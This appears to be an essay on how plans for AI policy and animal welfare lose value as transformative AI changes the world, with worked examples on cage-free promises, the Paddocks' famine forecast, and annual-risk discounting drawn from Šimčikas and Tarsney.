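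Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to slowing down without stopping. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop the car. He had likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but he changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

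Driving slowly in fog helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Whether Häggström is right depends partly on the question that divides Christiano and Yudkowsky. If weaker systems show the same faults as dangerous ones, only more clumsily, 60 days of testing may reveal them. Otherwise, good test results could make people more confident just before something goes badly wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

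Others worry that regulation would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Amodei had already answered this objection in August, in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting the smaller companies.

A slowdown also gives everything else more time to change. If governments delayed transformative AI by five years, developers would have longer to test each system, but plans that rely on today's politics would be more likely to fail.

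## Which plans still work after technology and society change deeply?

AI companies currently depend on machine learning researchers, which gives those researchers some power over them. If enough researchers formed a union and refused to work for companies that crossed certain lines, the companies would have to take notice. But once AI systems do the research, a strike would do little to hurt the companies, even if the union kept all its members and its right to strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest such a union in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and think researchers would have to form it soon, before they lose most of this influence.

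The main objection to relying on today's knowledge is that many plans, like the union, work because particular people have certain powers and reasons to use them, and deep change can take away either. Sometimes the institution disappears, as when a government abolishes the agency that enforces a law. The union would survive but stop mattering, which is harder to spot. A plan can even start to do the opposite of what its supporters wanted, as may happen with the American export controls on chips. Supporters may be slow to notice because officials will still be enforcing the controls as before.

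Knowing why a plan works helps people predict whether it will still work after conditions change. For example, someone who knows that strikes work because employers can't easily replace the strikers can predict that strikes will be less effective if automation makes workers easier to replace.

### The famine that didn't come

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock predicted mass starvation in poor countries and proposed that the United States ration its food aid by triage. Aid would go to countries it could save. The Paddocks judged India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving and said they should get none.

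In 1966, India relied heavily on American grain. An average of three ships a day brought food from the United States, according to ThePrint, and people ate it almost as soon as it landed. Whether to keep sending it depended largely on how fast Indian harvests would grow. Suppose a country grows 90% of the food it needs, and both its harvest and its needs grow by 2% a year. The gap never closes, and the country needs more aid every year. If the harvest grows by 5% a year instead, while needs still grow by 2%, it catches up in the fourth year and the aid can end.

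In 1967 India began distributing new wheat varieties bred by the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, along with large amounts of fertiliser. The Conversation reports that the predicted famine never came. According to The Wire, India produced 16.5 million tonnes of wheat in 1968, 45% more than the year before, then 20 million in 1970 and 32 million in 1980. The Paddocks knew about Borlaug's wheat when they predicted the famine, but they didn't think it would be enough.

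The 45% jump overstates the effect of the new wheat. It implies a 1967 harvest of about 11.4 million tonnes, which followed two years of drought, so part of the jump was recovery. From 1968 to 1980 production grew by 94%, or about 5.7% a year, which is still very fast. These figures also measure total production, which rises when farmers sow more land with wheat, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth came from better yields.

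There is a serious argument that the new wheat mattered much less than people think. An article on the campaign site GMWatch points out that in 1968 the rains returned, wheat prices were good and farmers had thousands of new wells. Other crops also did well that year. Total grain production had been growing faster than the population before the drought, and it grew no faster than before during the Green Revolution, the spread of the new seeds and fertiliser. Glenn Stone, whose 2019 paper appears in Janata Weekly's *Myths About the Green Revolution*, sees no evidence that India had a famine in the mid-1960s or was about to have one. S. S. Johl, an agricultural economist who helped make policy in those years, disagrees, and told ThePrint that the 1960s "could be called a famine for India".

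If Johl is right, the Paddocks' advice is a good example of how structural change can make a plan wrong, because new technology changed what a shipment of grain could achieve. If Stone is right, the Paddocks misread the India of 1967, perhaps by mistaking a drought for a trend, and would have been wrong even if nothing had changed. Either way, their advice was dangerous because deaths from starvation couldn't be reversed, whereas the United States could have stopped sending grain in any later year.

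The case can't show how often structural change ruins plans, since people remember *Famine 1975!* largely because it was so wrong.

### Before and after the shift

Animal charities already face this problem. Two people who mostly work on AI spent about three days advising one of them, Anima International, on what very advanced AI would mean for its work. They divided its options by whether the benefits would come in a "normal(ish)" era, when people can still picture the world as today's with some adjustments, or in a transformed era, when AI or something else has upended almost everything. The world might get steadily stranger, and farming might change later than other things, so the advisers don't expect a clean break between the two eras.

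The main reason to aim at the normal era is that there is evidence about what works in it. The era may also last a long time, if AI progress slows or matters less than expected. But it may end before a campaign has achieved anything. Whether a plan for a normal 2045 works also depends on why 2045 is still normal. A campaign for better farms can continue if AI stalled because investors lost patience, but probably not if it stalled because a nuclear war set science back by generations. And without powerful AI, campaigners can't use it to help animals.

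Much more may be at stake in the transformed era, but the advisers know of no strong way to affect it predictably. Animals' problems might also end without intervention because cheaper technology replaces farms, or become irrelevant because nothing is left alive. Some people reply that the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of success justifies the effort. The advisers reject this because they don't know whether most such efforts would help or harm. A 1% chance of doing a million units of good has an expected value of 10,000 units, but an equal chance of doing a million units of harm reduces that to zero. In the advisers' example of such harm, people train AI systems to hold fixed ideas about how to treat farm animals well, and the systems might then keep farms going in order to run them kindly, when animal farming would otherwise have died out.

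So they would count no effects after the shift unless someone can give a specific reason to expect them to last. One way to follow this advice is to favour quick results. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* suggests work like the Shrimp Welfare Project's, which helps farmers adopt less painful methods of slaughter. Many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, which may be too slow. But the post rates favouring quick results as the least promising option it considers. If the state of farming when transformative AI arrives affects what happens afterwards, abolishing factory farms before then could matter far more than a few years of reduced suffering.

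### Would McDonald's keep its promise about eggs?

Campaigners have persuaded many food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The advisers doubted that McDonald's would keep such a promise once AI had transformed the economy. A reader objected, and the exchange that followed helps clarify what a plan needs to survive such a change.

The reader described six ways the world might look in 2050. In three of them, the promise is irrelevant because there are no physical humans left, people eat completely different food, or they eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's. It might still matter in the other three, where society changes radically but McDonald's survives, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or nobody builds human-level AI. The reader saw no reason to think the last three were much less likely than the first three.

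Another reader gave a 65% chance to a world without physical humans, mostly because everyone would be dead. They gave 15% to completely different food, 15% to no human-level AI, and about 5% to everything else. On these numbers, the promise might matter in at most 20% of futures, compared with about half for the first reader. The two estimates differ considerably, but neither is close to zero.

Even if McDonald's still exists, its cage-free promise may not help hens. One of the advisers replied that a rise of about 40% in the price of eggs already gives companies an excuse to drop these promises, and that new robot managers in a transformed world would have a much better one. If the company did feel bound, companies in a world where machines can run McDonald's would probably soon find something more profitable than keeping hens in cages, which might be even crueller and which the promise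 wouldn't forbid. Someone else pointed out that people might become so rich that nobody cares about the extra cost of cage-free eggs. McDonald's would then keep its promise, but the hens would have left their cages without it.

Suppose, in the worlds where the promise might matter, there is an even chance that McDonald's keeps it, and if so, an even chance that its hens would otherwise be in cages. The first reader's 50% then falls to 12.5%, and the second reader's 20% falls to 5%. I don't think anyone knows the right numbers, but the multiplication shows how the first reader could be right that McDonald's will survive and still be too hopeful about the promise. The brand and the restaurants can last while the costs that made the promise useful disappear.

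Customers may be the most durable part of the arrangement. One reader argued that, if humanity survives, most of the same people would still be alive within ten years of transformative AI, with much the same tastes and habits, because a society's values change mainly as new generations replace old ones. If that's right, a campaign that changes what people want from their food is more likely to have a lasting effect than one that gets a promise from a manager, though it is probably also harder to win.

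### A two-year world and a nine-year world

Ord's comparison of 2028 and 2035, in an essay for Forethought, illustrates the same problem for people who work on AI. By 2035, Ord writes, China may have invaded Taiwan, for example, and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. The core technology may also be different. Nine years before the essay, nobody had built a large language model or the transformer, the design today's models use.

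People who warn about AI may also have less influence in 2035. If years pass without the dramatic effects they described, others may decide they were wrong. Ord therefore suggests that anyone who takes a late arrival seriously should be less willing to say things that will look discredited by then, or to compromise their values to please whoever runs companies and governments now. He also suggests that they spend less time following daily AI news.

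This advice has a drawback if AI arrives in 2028. Someone who wants to influence a company's decisions that year has to deal with the people who run it now, and probably to follow the news. A reputation for patience and independence is more useful in 2035, when other people will be in charge and may remember who flattered the previous leaders.

The animal advocate mentioned earlier, who sees no plausible future with both transformative AI and factory farming, would probably find even Ord's 2035 too familiar if AI keeps advancing. The advocate complains that some colleagues expect AI to soon work out how to grow cheap meat from animal cells, yet still expect farm lobbies to get the product banned. These colleagues treat AI only as a tool for speeding up research. But an AI that could do that research could also run campaigns, write laws and manage companies, so there is no good reason to expect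 it to transform research but leave politics unchanged.

The claim that there is no middle ground is a fair criticism of plans that let AI change only the part of the world the planner finds convenient, but it depends partly on a definition. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society enormously, so it can't leave society as it was. Very capable AI, however, might exist for years in a society that changes slowly. Even the Industrial Revolution left some institutions in place, including England's Parliament. We therefore can't tell from the size of the overall change whether a ban on cultivated meat would last.

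### Why might institutions slow everything down?

A hospital might acquire an AI system that reads scans better than its radiologists do. However good the system is, the hospital can't rely on it until regulators approve it, insurers decide who pays for its mistakes, and somebody reorganises the department.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of the future on this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects. But they expect these to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it happen at different speeds, and organisations and laws then have to adapt. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners had to change how they organised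 production before they benefited much from electric power.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives air traffic control as an example of how slow adoption can be. It still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. This example is weaker, because use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Much of the delay seems to have come from users having to pick the model from a menu. A planner who counts on slow adoption needs to know whether the obstacle is hard to remove, as in air traffic control, or easy to remove, as in ChatGPT.

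*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out a reply from people who expect faster change. Earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption, but a sufficiently capable AI might fit itself to each organisation, solve the problems that hold up its own use and learn on the job. Adopting it would then be more like hiring a new employee than installing an electric motor, which needed a new factory around it. People who expect slower change answer that regulators, courts and power grids would still delay adoption however capable the system was, and that organised opposition could delay it further.

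Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. A common objection to the claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases is that new drugs must go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think the analysis should start there and go on to ask whether people can make drug testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. They think institutions are an important source of stability in a turbulent time and also need serious reform.

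Obstacles such as clinical trials may not keep the world familiar for as long as planners expect. As AI gets better at finding drugs, patients and companies lose more by waiting for trials, so they will push harder to shorten them.

Even people who hold the normal-technology view, and so expect today's institutions to last, don't conclude that planners can foresee what those institutions will have to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that normal doesn't mean predictable. They think nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if the technology doesn't improve at all. When they reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI in 2026, they found the technical predictions eerily accurate but the predictions about society mostly wrong about the direction of change. They refuse to describe 2035 or 2045 and recommend resilience, meaning the ability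 to cope with whatever comes.

Like the animal advocate, they think a middle position is hard to hold. Their view and its rival rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, and mixing the two can produce an inconsistent position. They expect that if their view is wrong, it will be entirely wrong, and they think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues have started testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. So far, expert reviewers have firmly rejected the agents' papers, though AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check.

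Technology can change some institutions much faster than others, even if a worldview treats change as all or nothing. In the same year, a programmer might work in a transformed industry while an air traffic controller still uses equipment from the 1960s. A planner therefore needs to ask how fast the institutions in her plan will change, and she can only partly infer that from the general argument about AI.

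### What can wait, and what can't?

A sceptic might say that if superintelligence is coming, people should work on making it safe and leave everything else until later. If it turns against us, nothing else will matter, and if it doesn't, it can solve our other problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. AI may soon make it pointless to search for new drugs by hand, and preparing now for advanced nanotechnology has limited value because it will probably come late.

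They would not wait to act on a problem that will arrive before AI can help with it. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and later, more powerful systems would then belong to that group. They also would not wait when the chance to act will close early. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Officials and chief executives also tend to stay in their posts for years, so people can influence today who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. This last plan fails if those leaders leave before it arrives, as could easily happen in Ord's 2035.

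Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and each would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it. This preference is reasonable if the first fifth matters most, as it does when value rises with the square root of a country's share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √20, or about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. Both countries would gain by agreeing in advance that the winner will share, but a country that has already won has no reason to sign.

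A winner that has already signed the agreement has little reason to keep its word, so the agreement fails unless something can still hold the winner to it. The usual reason for acting while the world is familiar is that people can predict more, but the parties to this agreement have to act early because they can't predict who will win.

### Rules that outlive their makers

A lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse and so lasts through later changes. Creating one is the most direct way for someone today to affect a transformed world. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that constitutions and scriptures last partly because people can copy the texts exactly. Similarly, a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and replace its staff with fresh copies indefinitely. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, lock-ins may become much easier to create.

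They expect important new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and note that the last major one, a 1967 treaty, has lasted nearly sixty years with hardly any changes. It remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, but for most of its history nobody could have made much money by breaking it. A rule that has lasted for that reason may fail once a company or country can profit from breaking it and is too strong for others to punish.

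A lock-in can also succeed but turn out to be a mistake. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth says that no being should have its genetic structure altered in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. One of Anima's advisers pointed out that this principle, though it sounds friendly to animals, could prevent people from engineering farm animals to feel less pain.

Preventing a bad lock-in usually takes less foresight than designing a good one, because it leaves the decision to people who will know more. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* gives the example of preventing a European ban on cultivated meat that could last for decades. The effort is wasted if the ban would soon have collapsed anyway, or if its supporters, who need to win only once, try again the following year.

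### Money, skills and people

Planners who don't know what they will need to do can build up resources and skills that would be useful in many situations. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* recommends research, training and larger financial reserves, so that organisations can act quickly at important moments with less concern for their funders' views.

Ord's essay for Forethought describes two efforts that grew in this way. About ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe talked about founding a field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Giving What We Can, which Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to help the poorest, has gained more than 10,000 members. Dafoe's field is the better evidence, because AI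 changed enormously while the field was growing. But Ord chose both examples knowing they had succeeded, and many other new fields and charities have failed.

Capacity is less flexible than it looks, because skills are useful only while human work is useful, and savings only while someone respects the owner's claim to them. The animal advocate who expects a very strange future points out that movements won't need experienced campaigners if AI is better at campaigning, and that courses on using AI will lose value as AI gets easier to use. The researchers' union also depends on human work remaining useful.

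An organisation that saves its resources for a decisive moment can also miss that moment. If AI improves a little each month, no single month may seem like the time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. A charity could use the same trigger for spending its reserves, but a strike by researchers would be much less effective by then because AI could already do half their work.

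MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour improving government decision-making in general, since that would help even with problems nobody has thought of. One proposal is to let civil servants who handle sensitive work use the best AI models, which they couldn't easily do at the time. This access would achieve little if ministers ignored good advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty.

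### Trends that set a minimum

Some consequences of a large trend are foreseeable even if most aren't. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Someone watching the first mill towns grow could reasonably have concluded that they would need clean water and drains, whatever the mills went on to make.

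The conclusions most likely to hold after deep changes in technology and society are those based on physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if nuclear fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. This would be true under any government and with any kind of reactor, so someone could work on the problem today without guessing what society will be like. But solving it would require some way to limit how much power people produce, and that depends on institutions nobody can foresee.

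Plans based on a trend fail if the trend stops, which is a real possibility with AI. They also fail if the planner concludes too much from the trend. In 1967 the Paddocks could be almost certain that India would have many more people to feed by 1975. That was reason enough to breed better wheat, dig wells and make fertiliser, which would have been useful with or without a famine. Their proposal to cut off food aid to India could be justified only if they were also right about its harvests.

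## How much should a plan's value be reduced for the chance that the world changes?

Suppose a charity persuades a supermarket to promise not to sell eggs from caged hens, and the promise keeps 1,000 hens a year out of cages. The promise could stop mattering in any year because the supermarket goes bankrupt, people switch to eggs made without hens, or AI transforms the food industry. To compare this campaign with another, the charity has to decide how many years of benefit to count.

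The simplest method assumes a constant annual risk of obsolescence, *h*, which is the chance each year that an effect that has lasted so far will end because the world has changed. The probability that the effect lasts *t* years is then (1 − *h*)ᵗ. At a risk of 10% a year, half of such effects end within about 6.6 years.

The expected total is the sum of these probabilities over all the years. For a benefit of 1 a year that starts now, it is

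1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … = 1/*h*.

At 10%, that comes to 10, so the supermarket's promise is worth 10,000 hens. If the benefit starts only after *d* years, the plan must first last through those years, so the total is (1 − *h*)ᵈ/*h*. The same promise, taking effect in ten years, is worth about 3,500 hens.

| Annual risk | Half of effects gone after | Total if a benefit of 1 a year starts now | Total if it starts in ten years |
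|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 50 | 41 |
| 5% | 14 years | 20 | 12 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 10 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 5 | 0.5 |

At 2%, a ten-year wait costs a plan less than a fifth of its value. At 20%, it costs nearly nine-tenths.

Hens that the promise protects in 2040 count as much as hens protected today. The reduction reflects the chance that the promise will no longer protect them by then. It applies to the plan, but not necessarily to the money behind it. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* describes a related problem in which a funder's capital earns interest while the good that a given action would do shrinks each year. Suppose a charity earns 5% on its savings, and a programme that helps animals immediately has a 10% chance of becoming useless within a year. If the charity has no other use for the money, it should spend now, because after waiting a year it can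 expect to do only 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as much good. But the charity keeps its money if the programme becomes useless while it waits. If that money could then do a little over half as much good elsewhere, waiting is at least as good as spending now.

### Where does the annual risk come from?

Most plans, like the salt charity's briefing, depend on several things, any of which can fail in any year. Research on how to help wild animals may take fifteen years to change any policy. Until then, it needs willing funders, political stability, working democratic institutions, people who still have influence over natural environments, and governments that still consider the environment when they make policy.

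Suppose each of these five conditions has a 97% chance of holding each year, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold for a year is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so the plan's annual risk is about 14%, even though each condition has only a 3% chance of failing. The chance that all five hold falls to 63% over three years (0.97¹⁵) and 10% over fifteen years (0.97⁷⁵).

The plan's chance of lasting fifteen years also depends on whether the five conditions tend to fail together. If a single event would break all five, the annual risk is only 3% and the chance is 63%. If the failures never overlap, the annual risk is 15% and the chance is 9%, so the 10% estimate, which assumes independence, is close to the worst case. Political stability and democratic institutions probably tend to fail together, so that estimate is probably too low.

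AI adds a further risk, and planners can estimate part of it from their timelines for transformative AI. Toby Ord's distribution, for example, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about 20% within five, 50% within twelve and 90% within a hundred. If it hasn't already arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is then about 3.5% for the first three years, 5.7% for the next two, 6.5% up to the twelfth year and 1.8% on average after that. The risk rises and then falls, so no constant rate fits it well.

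These are also the chances that AI arrives, which differ somewhat from the chances that a plan fails. Weaker AI systems could make a campaign obsolete before then, or the campaign could continue for years afterwards because farming changes more slowly than software.

### How long will promises about Polish hens matter?

The most detailed use of this method for animals is Šimčikas's *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, which the charity commissioned to estimate how much its Polish campaigns achieve per dollar. Šimčikas notes that evaluators often assume a reform has an impact for a conservative period, such as five years, when fifty might be just as reasonable and would make the campaign look ten times as cost-effective.

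Šimčikas used three curves to estimate the impact of companies' promises to go cage-free. The first is the share of hens that will be cage-free at companies that keep their promises. The second is the share that would have been cage-free without professional campaigning, which rises over time, mostly because the European Union might ban cages anyway. The third is the chance that the promises are still relevant. For each year, Šimčikas subtracted the second from the first and multiplied the difference by the third. The results add up to 26 years of impact.

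The third curve accounts for the risk that the world changes. The annual risk is 1.5% until 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150 and 1% after that, to allow for catastrophes, social collapse, cultivated meat, animals bred not to suffer and unforeseen changes. After 25 years at 1.5%, the promises have a 69% chance of still being relevant. After about twelve more years at 2.5%, the chance falls to 50%, so the median period of relevance is about 37 years.

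These rates are based partly on intuition and partly on a public forecast about chickens farmed for meat. Forecasters expected the number slaughtered to be about the same in 2052 as now, but only 12% of today's number in 2122. Under Šimčikas's rates, the promises have an 11% chance of being relevant in 2122, which is close to the forecast's 12%. However, the forecast leaves out futures where humanity goes extinct or loses its developed society. Šimčikas made only a small adjustment for extinction, and later wrote that a larger one might have been reasonable.

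The advisers who helped Anima think about advanced AI drew a steeper curve, which cuts the median from 37 years to nine. They consider it oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they think it accounts better for AI. They also refer to a model with a risk of 10% a year, but a constant 10% gives a median of 6.6 years. A median of nine years requires a constant risk of about 7.4% a year, or 1.5% a year for about three years and 10% a year after that.

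Suppose the promises make a full difference for thirty years, until a European ban makes them unnecessary. Cutting the median to a quarter then only halves their value, from about 24 years of expected impact with Šimčikas's rates to about 12 with a constant 7.4%. The value falls less than the median because many of the years lost under the constant rate come after the ban, when the promises would have had no further benefit anyway.

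A slower plan loses much more value. If a campaign won't help any hens until 2045, its chance of still being relevant then is about 74% on the original rates and 21% on the steeper ones. So even a rough adjustment for AI can change how a charity ranks its projects, although it may hardly affect a choice between two projects that both produce results within three years.

### What if nobody knows the annual risk?

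People are unsure about *h*, and putting its average into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 2%, because AI progress stalls and institutions change slowly, or 20%, because AI transforms one industry after another, for an average of 11%.

| Years | Still works if the risk is 2% | Still works if it is 20% | Average of the two | Constant 11% | Share of surviving value in the stable case |
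|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 62% | 56% | 73% |
| 10 | 82% | 11% | 46% | 31% | 88% |
| 20 | 67% | 1% | 34% | 10% | 98% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.1% | 27% | 3% | 99.8% |

A plan that has to last thirty years has a 27% chance of doing so, nine times what the average rate suggests. Nearly all of that chance comes from the stable case, so a slow-acting plan in effect relies on the world staying stable, even if its designers didn't think of it that way.

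Someone designing such a plan should therefore picture the stable world in detail and mostly ignore the transformed one. Research that takes thirty years to help wild animals doesn't need to work in a world that AI has transformed by 2035, because it will almost certainly have failed there. It needs to suit whatever kept the stable world stable. For example, if AI stalled because governments banned large training runs, those governments will be used to regulating technology, and the researchers might plan to work with regulators.

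The probability of the stable case also matters much more than the exact risk in the unstable one. If the chance of stability falls from 50% to 10%, the plan's chance of lasting thirty years falls from 27% to under 6%. Raising the risk in the unstable case from 20% to 30% makes almost no difference. If there is no middle ground between the two cases, as *The future will be weirder than that* argues, a funder of slow projects should spend most of its forecasting effort on whether AI progress will slow down.

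Tarsney describes the same result in another way. If events that would end a plan's effect come at a fixed but unknown rate, each year without one is evidence that the rate is low. In the example, someone who initially estimates the annual risk at 11% should lower that estimate to about 4% if the plan is still working after ten years, and to about 2% if it is still working after thirty. As the horizon lengthens, the right discount rate approaches the lowest rate that seemed possible at the start.

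Some evidence from politics suggests that risks fall with age. A reader of Šimčikas's estimate pointed to a study of more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. An effect that started at 100 points and shrank by the same proportion each year to reach 40 after 20 years would be about 1 point after 100 years (0.4⁵ is about 0.01).

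But animal charities may not learn much about their own plans from the study. The reader doubted that the pattern would hold in such an uncertain future. Šimčikas was less worried about Poland repealing a ban on fur farms than about the farms moving to other countries. If the farms moved, the ban would still be in force, and a study of referendums would count it as a success.

### Can an effect last for thousands of years?

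Tarsney applies this kind of discount to effects in the very far future. His model covers attempts to move the world into a better state that then lasts. An attempt like this has to meet four conditions:

- Importance: the new state is much better than the alternative.
- Tractability: people can make the new state noticeably more likely.
- Persistence: once the world is in the new state, it tends to stay there.
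- Complement persistence: without the intervention, the world would have stayed in the worse state.

People easily forget to consider whether a change would have happened anyway. If the European Union is going to ban cages in 2055 whatever campaigners do, a cage-free promise they win from a company in 2025 makes a difference for at most thirty years, even if the company keeps it forever.

In the model, certain events cancel the difference the intervention made. Tarsney's main example is an effort to prevent human extinction. A later catastrophe could kill everyone anyway, or another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from space and take humanity's place. After either event, what follows no longer depends on whether the original effort succeeded. If such events come at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ, which is almost the same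 as (1 − *h*)ᵗ when the risk is small.

Tarsney then compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked only on reducing this risk for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The model counts only benefits that occur at least a thousand years from now.

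In the steady-state version, people stay on Earth, and civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year. The expected gain per year is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 0.00012 healthy years. As with the hens, dividing by the annual risk, *r*, gives the total, so preventing extinction beats public health only if 0.00012/*r* is more than 10,000. This means *r* must be below about 0.000000012, or fewer than one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

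The threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If the million dollars reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the threshold rises to 0.006 events a year, or about one every 170 years. Tarsney thinks a civilisation could realistically be that stable.

In the growth version, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. With the original pessimistic inputs, the threshold is about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Growth makes the total far more sensitive to the rate. Over much of the range, a rate ten times lower makes the total about 10,000 times larger, compared with about ten times larger in the steady-state version.

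These thresholds are for human survival and don't apply directly to a law or a company's promise. Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to have higher cancelling rates, because later generations can undo them or make them anyway. Even at 1% a year, the lowest of Šimčikas's rates, the promises about Polish hens would have about a one in 23,000 chance of mattering in a thousand years.

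Uncertainty about the rate helps Tarsney's case just as it helps slow plans in the hen example. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the cancelling rate is one in a million a year or lower. Those chances alone make preventing extinction at least 47 times as good as public health.

Tarsney isn't entirely comfortable with this result, which relies on a one in a million chance that the future is both vast and stable, multiplied by a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the money makes the difference. He measures how far a choice depends on such chances by how much probability people would have to ignore, at the best and worst ends of the possible outcomes, before the other option came out ahead. On some plausible views that amount could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less, while more optimistic assumptions could raise it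 to 10⁻⁸ or more. He leaves open whether people should ignore chances that small. An anonymous reviewer suggested a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for some of his more ambitious scenarios, such as capturing the whole energy output of stars, but Tarsney considers that overconfident.

### Is an effect worth nothing after the world changes?

The discount assumes that an effect keeps its full value until the world changes and is worth nothing afterwards. Anima's advisers suggest the even simpler rule of counting nothing that happens more than ten years from now. They call this viable but very simplistic.

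A charity that uses a ten-year cut-off as shorthand for a steady risk of 10% a year will overvalue quick plans and undervalue slow ones. One reader estimated that a donation to the Shrimp Welfare Project takes about 1.6 years to produce a working machine for stunning shrimp, which then helps for ten years. The cut-off keeps 84% of that benefit, while the steady risk keeps only about 52%. For a plan whose benefits begin in eleven years, the cut-off keeps nothing and the steady risk keeps 31%.

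Some readers also thought the advisers were too confident that the world would soon be transformed. One thought there was a more than 50% chance that AI's main impact is over ten years away or isn't that radical. If the risk is constant, this implies a less than 6.7% chance of transformation each year. Another preferred an annual discount of 3%, which implies about 33 years of impact, because they expected AI to take around twenty years to automate all remote work.

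Some effects could become more valuable after the world changes. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply, should give more weight to the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. One commenter on the post suggests that if new technology might greatly extend life, the life expectancy of someone alive today should perhaps be over 100 years. A child saved from malaria this year would then gain more if the world is transformed than if it stays familiar. The same commenter concedes that if AI changes the world slowly, today's benefits will last longer after it arrives, which weakens the case for a steeper discount.

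Effects can also turn harmful. Suppose the supermarket's promise keeps 1,000 hens a year out of cages while today's conditions last. After conditions change, the promise does as much harm as putting 500 hens a year into cages, perhaps because it commits the company to egg farming when the company would otherwise have given up eggs. If the annual risk of change is 10%, the expected benefit in the fifth year is 0.59 × 1,000 − 0.41 × 500, or about 385 hens. By the tenth year it is about 23, and from the eleventh it is negative.

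Discounting a plan's benefit for the chance that the world changes can't show whether the plan would do harm in the changed world, because multiplying a benefit by a probability can shrink it but never make it negative. Planners have to estimate separately what the effect would be worth in that world. Anima's advisers give the example of existing instructions for the US Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, which mean that farming animals can bring in money even when nobody wants the meat. If rules like this survive the arrival of advanced AI, they could keep factory farms open after people have stopped eating what the farms produce.

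Tarsney raises a similar problem for human survival. An interstellar civilisation might last for millions of years but drift between good and terrible institutions, so the expected value of ensuring that it exists could be close to zero. He doubts that the good and the bad would cancel out almost exactly, but thinks the worry deserves investigation. If the bad periods outweighed the good ones, the outcome would be worse the longer the civilisation lasted.

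### How much can a guess decide?

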